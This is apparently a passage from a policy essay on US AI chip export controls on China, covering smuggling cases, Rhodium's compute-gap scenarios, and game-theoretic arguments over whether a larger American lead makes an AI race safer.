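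A lead of one chip generation was small. IFP estimated that H200s nearly equalled Blackwell chips on many tasks that involve running a finished model, though Blackwells did up to five times better on the tasks that suited them best. In training, Blackwells had a 1.5-fold advantage. A Chinese developer could therefore match an American training cluster by spending about 50 per cent more, and IFP expected Beijing to subsidise part of the difference.

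Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that tighter chip controls would only speed China's path to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it reliant on American compute, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026. Developers write software for the chips they own, and replacing it is costly. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* describes the administration's case for selling as a bet that controlled sales to approved customers, with the government taking a share of the revenue, would preserve more leverage than refusing to sell.

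American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* replies that American business leaders made the same argument decades ago, and that China opens its market only until it has acquired the technology. Sullivan raised a more immediate objection, telling The Wire China that lack of compute was the biggest obstacle to frontier AI in China and that by selling the H200 "we're essentially solving China's problem for it". He said the chip belonged inside the small yard.

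I think Sullivan has the stronger argument, at least in the short run, because the dependence argument works only if Nvidia's chips replace Chinese ones. In September 2026 Huawei put off selling AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A company that sells everything it can make loses few sales to a competitor, so imported H200s would mostly add to China's total supply of AI chips. Dependence could still matter later, if Chinese factories start to produce more than their customers want.

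### Smuggling, remote access and the November 2026 rule

Until late 2026 a Chinese company could legally rent chips it could not legally buy. BIS could have restricted this through conditions on export licences, but it had not used that power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that the omission might be deliberate, because renting let Washington see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud services, and left access that Washington could cut off later.

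Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how legal rental and alleged smuggling can overlap. McGuire recounts the case in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drawing on reporting by The New York Times. In October 2023 BIS barred sales of advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. About three weeks later a newly formed Singapore entity took ownership of Megaspeed, and within days Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider, although it had no customers and little money. Megaspeed then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars, and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without a licence, because on paper it was Singaporean.

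Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He did not say how many chips Megaspeed had received, which leaves a large unknown in every estimate of China's compute.

On 16 November 2026 BIS barred Chinese companies from renting large quantities of the chips they may not buy, and required licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also reimposed restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung. A week later the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to those listed.

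*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that China's commerce ministry objected the day after the rule came out. It also reports that Nvidia's Hopper shipments to China had halted, leaving companies that had planned around the H200 looking for substitutes.

The policy was still unsettled in early December. Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, had promised tighter controls if officials confirmed that the most advanced chips had reached China. McGuire expected Congress to pass a bill by the end of the year that would keep Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months, and another that would ban sales of the best chipmaking machines China can still buy. But American law still allowed companies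 to sell AI chips to Chinese firms in the United States, since those sales are not exports.

### Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated how large the compute gap would be under each of the two possible policies. It defines the gap as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

In its transactional scenario, Trump makes a deal under which Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud providers. In its strict scenario, the government enforces the rules on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each scenario has two versions, with China expanding its own chip production either slowly or quickly.

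| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow Chinese expansion | Gap in 2030, fast Chinese expansion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transactional | 7x (peak) | 5x | 3x |
| Strict | 12x (up from 6x) | 17x | 5x |

American policy largely determines the outcome in 2027, when Chinese factories cannot yet make up for lost imports. By 2030, Chinese output matters at least as much. Rhodium thinks a muddle between the two policies is the most likely result, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

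In the table, American policy and Chinese production vary independently, which critics of the doctrine dispute. If strict controls cause Chinese production to expand quickly and generous sales cause it to expand slowly, the relevant cells are both 5x. Strict controls would then give the United States a larger lead for a few years but no added advantage by 2030.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

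The best statistical evidence for this objection concerns software. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) tracks how often developers copied language-model projects on GitHub to modify them. Around major American policy events, average weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest around chip restrictions. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently.

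The usual example is DeepSeek, which released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Days later, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. R1 was an efficient open model from a company that could not buy the best chips. But DeepSeek relied on the H800, which the first version of the rules allowed, so R1 is weak evidence about what a developer can do under effective controls. DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips.

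Jin and colleagues say that they found an association. The controls came weeks before the release of ChatGPT, which gave developers everywhere a reason to take up language models. Open models and cheap methods also appeal to any company short of money.

Sullivan replies that Beijing had made chips a priority before the controls. The record supports him on government policy. Jin and colleagues note that China's 13th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2016, already named technological self-reliance as a national priority. But the controls could still have made that priority more urgent for the state, and they changed the incentives of Chinese chip buyers, who had not been obliged to share it.

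Even if the controls had doubled Huawei's output, the extra output would equal about 2 per cent of Nvidia's production on Somala and Bye's figures, much less than China could gain by importing freely. For the objection to succeed, the effect has to compound over many years, and the ban on lithography machines limits how fast it can.

Purchasing records could help separate the two explanations. Washington restricted the H20, released it and then approved the H200, and shipments later stopped. If Chinese companies cut their Huawei orders and software work when Nvidia chips were available, and raised them when supplies ended, the controls were driving the switch. If orders climbed steadily throughout, that would support Sullivan's account. Orders would be better evidence than deliveries, because a shortage of Huawei chips could hide the effect in deliveries.

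A second test would compare Chinese investment in advanced chips with investment in the older kinds that the United States never restricted. A general state push should raise both, while a reaction to the controls should raise investment mainly in the restricted kinds after October 2022. Efficient Chinese models could be compared with those from developers outside China who lacked the money for more compute. If those developers turned to the same methods at the same time, the export controls probably did little to cause the shift in China.

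## Whether a larger lead makes an AI race safer

A country that is well ahead in AI can slow down and still keep its lead. If an American company finds that its newest model is hard to control, it may need months to fix the problem, and it will be more willing to take that time if no rival can overtake it in the meantime. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could give up some of it to work on safety. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

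Sullivan did not argue in his 2022 speech that a larger lead makes an AI race safer. But the claim matters to his doctrine because, if it is true, a larger American lead would be good for everyone, including China.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the idea. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

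A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds first, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team does not care who wins when enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, so it can expect at most *s* − Δ from winning, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) from letting the leader win. The follower has no reason to try to win this way as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

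| Lead (Δ) | Leader's safety at enmity 1 | Leader's safety at enmity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

At enmity 1, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent with a lead of 0.2 and 50 per cent with a lead of 0.5. Nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing on this scale, so these are not forecasts. But the formula supports the safety argument, since a bigger lead makes the leader more careful. It also implies that halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead.

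The lead that matters is the one over the closest competitor. The doctrine is about the lead over China, but several American companies build frontier models, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes them as being in an outright race for customers and investment. A company that was a year ahead of every Chinese developer but a week ahead of its closest American competitor would have only a week to spare, and chip controls on China would not give it any more time.

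More competitors also raise the risk of disaster in the model. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the formulas give a 67 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

### How a rival might react

In their model, Armstrong and colleagues assign capabilities at random and hold enmity fixed. A government that follows the doctrine widens its lead on purpose, partly by holding its rival back. If that makes the rival more hostile, the leader can end up less safe. For example, if the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level in the model falls slightly, from 0.4 to 0.375. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through measures such as sharing technology and merging projects, which are close to the opposite of an export control.

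In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the United States could provoke a race that has not really started. They see little sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it is trying to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They warn that Beijing may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. The evidence that China is not already racing is fairly weak, because a government racing in secret would look much the same from outside, but the warning does not depend on that evidence.

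The worst reaction to a large American lead would be an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. (Schmidt had chaired the commission that endorsed the two-generation standard.) If China made such a threat and intended to carry it out, a very large lead would be dangerous to hold, and the United States might never get to use it for work on safety.

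Rendall and colleagues are not sure that states would carry out such attacks, because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage might not stop a programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also expect a race to make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, where a large share of the world's advanced chips are made.

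Sullivan answered a version of this worry in the summer of 2025 on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host, Nathan Labenz, compared the chip controls to the American oil embargo that preceded Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Sullivan replied that people who make this comparison often also claim that the controls do not work. He said the Chinese government largely believes it will soon make enough good chips, and that he had seen no evidence that it thought it must go to war over them.

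That is a fair reply about 2025, but it depends on Beijing not feeling badly hurt. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, the compute gap reaches 12 to one in 2027. If that happened, Chinese leaders would have less reason to be relaxed, so Sullivan's reassurance becomes weaker as the doctrine succeeds.

### When a closer race is safer

A follower may also take more risks because it is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until they have learned to make it safer. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower holds back, and the danger rises if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly close, it cuts corners to try to win anyway, and the danger falls if it catches up because it no longer needs to take that risk.

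In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger lead always makes the race safer because the follower knows it cannot win at an acceptable risk, so it never tries. But a follower that might get lucky has a reason to try, so a larger lead does not always help.

The second case looks much like the present one, with Chinese models months behind American ones and relations poor. If the hostility is great enough, a lead of this size could be more dangerous than a tie. The doctrine would then make the race safer only if it pushed China so far behind that a gamble had almost no chance of success. Rhodium's scenarios suggest such a lead would be hard to sustain if Chinese chip production grows quickly.

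### What China has done

The Chinese government describes the controls as containment and suppression, and it has retaliated. In July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and in December 2024 it banned their export to the United States, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. Sullivan called the early restrictions manageable.

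China's later measures were more serious. In his Foreign Affairs essay *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) notes that China has cut off processed rare earths and magnets, which modern motors and weapons need, during trade disputes. Those disputes involved much more than chips, so it would be wrong to blame the doctrine for all of this. But Beijing now has a way to make new controls more harmful to the countries that impose them.

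The controls have not stopped the United States and China from talking. In November 2024, two years after the first chip rules and one year after BIS tightened them, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries also opened a dialogue on AI risk and renewed an agreement on scientific cooperation. In November 2026, BIS issued its rule on rented compute days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen.

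This is good evidence that China will negotiate while controls are in force, and it counts against the claim that the doctrine makes diplomacy impossible. It is much weaker evidence about a deal to limit AI. The nuclear statement did not require either side to accept inspections, give up a weapon or slow its research. An agreement on frontier AI might require all three, and nobody knows whether China would be more willing to agree if it could buy the restricted chips.

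### Spending the lead on speed

In the race model, the leader gains nothing by winning early, so it uses its whole margin for safety. Real leaders may want to use theirs to gain customers, build a stronger army or extend their lead.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that American politicians and companies have used the race with China mainly as a reason to drop safeguards. In May 2025, for instance, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, and its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the moratorium did not become law. Two months earlier, OpenAI had described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030" in its advice to the government.

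Abiri also thinks the speed is worth little because leads disappear quickly, citing a performance gap that shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. A small percentage gap can still mean a real lag in time, but even the seven months that Epoch AI measured is not much time to solve a hard safety problem, and a leader that stopped completely could use that time only once.

A supporter of the doctrine could reply that Abiri is arguing against deregulation, and that a government can restrict chip exports while regulating its own companies strictly. That is true, and Sullivan wants both. In *The Tech High Ground* he writes that people who think safety holds the United States back "have it backward", because companies and officials adopt a technology faster when they trust it.

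But the doctrine's wording makes this harder, because a country that wants "as large of a lead as possible" is never far enough ahead to slow down, and any safety rule that causes a month's delay counts as a loss. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials who cannot bear to fall behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want to use its lead for safety, whereas the Trump administration has sought dominance in AI with little apparent concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want.

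Safety research can also be partly self-defeating. Stafford and colleagues find that when rivals are holding back their most dangerous technology, making it somewhat safer may lead them to use it. The leader's extra months then add less safety than it expected, or even none.

### The argument about pacing

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company that competes with OpenAI and Google, proposed using the lead to improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably.

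He also wanted Washington to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines out of China, and to act against smugglers and Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Rhodium Group links these controls to the proposed slowdown through recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which could eventually proceed without human help. If that is dangerous enough to justify a speed limit, it may also give whoever gets there first a decisive advantage, so the United States can safely slow down only if China does too.

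Chip controls are supposed to give the United States more time to slow down before China catches up. Suppose China is seven months behind and the United States halves its pace. If China keeps its old pace, it closes the gap by half a month every month and catches up after 14 months. If chip controls cut China's pace by a quarter, catching up takes 28 months.

These illustrative figures probably exaggerate how quickly China would catch up, because they treat its pace as independent of America's. Chinese developers train some of their models on answers from American ones, so they would have less to copy if American models improved more slowly. The United States may therefore have more freedom to slow down alone than the argument implies, at least until Chinese developers reach the frontier.

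Karpf objects to who is making the proposal. Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei published it, and Karpf does not think the AI industry should regulate itself. A general slowdown could help whoever is ahead when it starts. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei set out principles for legislation, which partly answers the objection about self-regulation. But Anthropic still has a commercial interest in the proposal, and it also stands to gain from controls that hold back Chinese competitors. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to want to hear it from someone with less at stake.

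Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejected the premise because he regarded recursive self-improvement as another normal step in AI development. If he is right, there is no decisive moment to prepare for and much less reason to slow either country.

Beijing called Amodei's plan a Cold War script. From its point of view, the plan requires China to accept a lasting disadvantage so that its rival has time to be careful. Chip controls can work without China's agreement, so the plan could succeed despite this objection. The objection matters much more for a complete pause. In December 2026 Amodei said he would support one only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). Such a freeze needs Beijing's consent and probably its cooperation with inspectors. Measures that make a partial slowdown feasible could therefore make a full pause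 harder to negotiate.

### Sullivan's later position

Sullivan has moved somewhat away from the language of winning. In *The Tech High Ground* he writes that the contest with China has no end date, and that Americans are mistaken to see it as a race to a finish line. His strategy still includes keeping the most advanced chips from China, along with manufacturing, military innovation and the spread of American technology abroad. He also wants cooperation with China on shared risks to be a core part of the policy.

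Sullivan connects the lead to safety mainly by arguing that a technologically stronger United States will have more leverage to secure agreements on managing risk. He cites the 2024 nuclear agreement as an example of what diplomacy can do, but he does not show that the chip controls helped bring it about.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model one way such a bargain might work. The follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards for coming first are high, whether this can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is. The leader needs something worth trading, which supports Sullivan's doctrine, but trading it means giving up part of its advantage. Sullivan has not said what the United States should offer.

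At Harvard in October 2026, Sullivan said that "perhaps the most important race of them all" was avoiding a race to the bottom, in which each side neglects safety because it is intent on beating the other. The Harvard Crimson reported that he did not think China was ready for an agreement on pacing, but that he expected some form of diplomacy before this period was over. He also rejected Senator Ted Cruz's view that American killer robots would be preferable to Chinese ones.

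He had sounded more competitive a year earlier. On The Cognitive Revolution he said he would like the United States to win the race to powerful AI, although he denied that the wider rivalry would end with a winner. Labenz asked whether both countries should renounce the pursuit of strategic dominance. Sullivan preferred to leave that ambiguous, but he said no other country should get so far ahead that it could threaten the United States and "there's nothing we can do about it". Chinese leaders could object to the largest possible American lead for the same reason, and he did not explain why they should accept it.

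Sullivan treats the question most carefully in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2026 Foreign Affairs essay written with Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. The answers give eight possible worlds, and the value of a lead differs in each.

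| | China racing | China not racing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | Tightest possible controls; a deal on restraint is plausible but fragile | The US can slow down alone for safety |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | The lead may be brief; controls at best buy time | A short period alone in front; more reason to hold back |
| Limited AI, hard to copy | Controls still slow China; widespread use matters more | A comfortable lead, with time for safety |
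| Limited AI, easy to copy | Controls bring less benefit and may backfire | The contest is mainly over whose systems spread |

A lead matters most if superintelligence is possible. Sullivan and Feldman think even a narrow lead could then be decisive, and a large one lasts only if it is hard to copy. The argument that a larger lead makes the race safer is strongest when the United States is far ahead and China is not trying to catch up. Even then, Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if America reached superintelligence, so the period without a race might end just when the extra time was most valuable.

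They accept that American policy can affect which world comes about, and say export controls affect how hard it is to catch up. They also say that whether China races will depend partly on how hard it thinks catching up would be. They do not consider that the controls might lead China to race by convincing it that the United States meant to keep it permanently behind. That reaction would move the world from the right-hand column to the left.

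Sullivan has mostly added conditions to the doctrine rather than revised it. He still wants the largest lead he can get in advanced computing, and in 2026 he called any relaxation of the chip controls a voluntary surrender of one of America's most decisive advantages. But he now says the lead should come with safety rules at home and talks with China. He comes closest to revising the doctrine in his essay with Feldman, where they admit that in some circumstances the controls would do little good or even do harm. To change the 2022 aim itself, he would also have to say how much of the lead he would give up for an agreement that made both countries safer.
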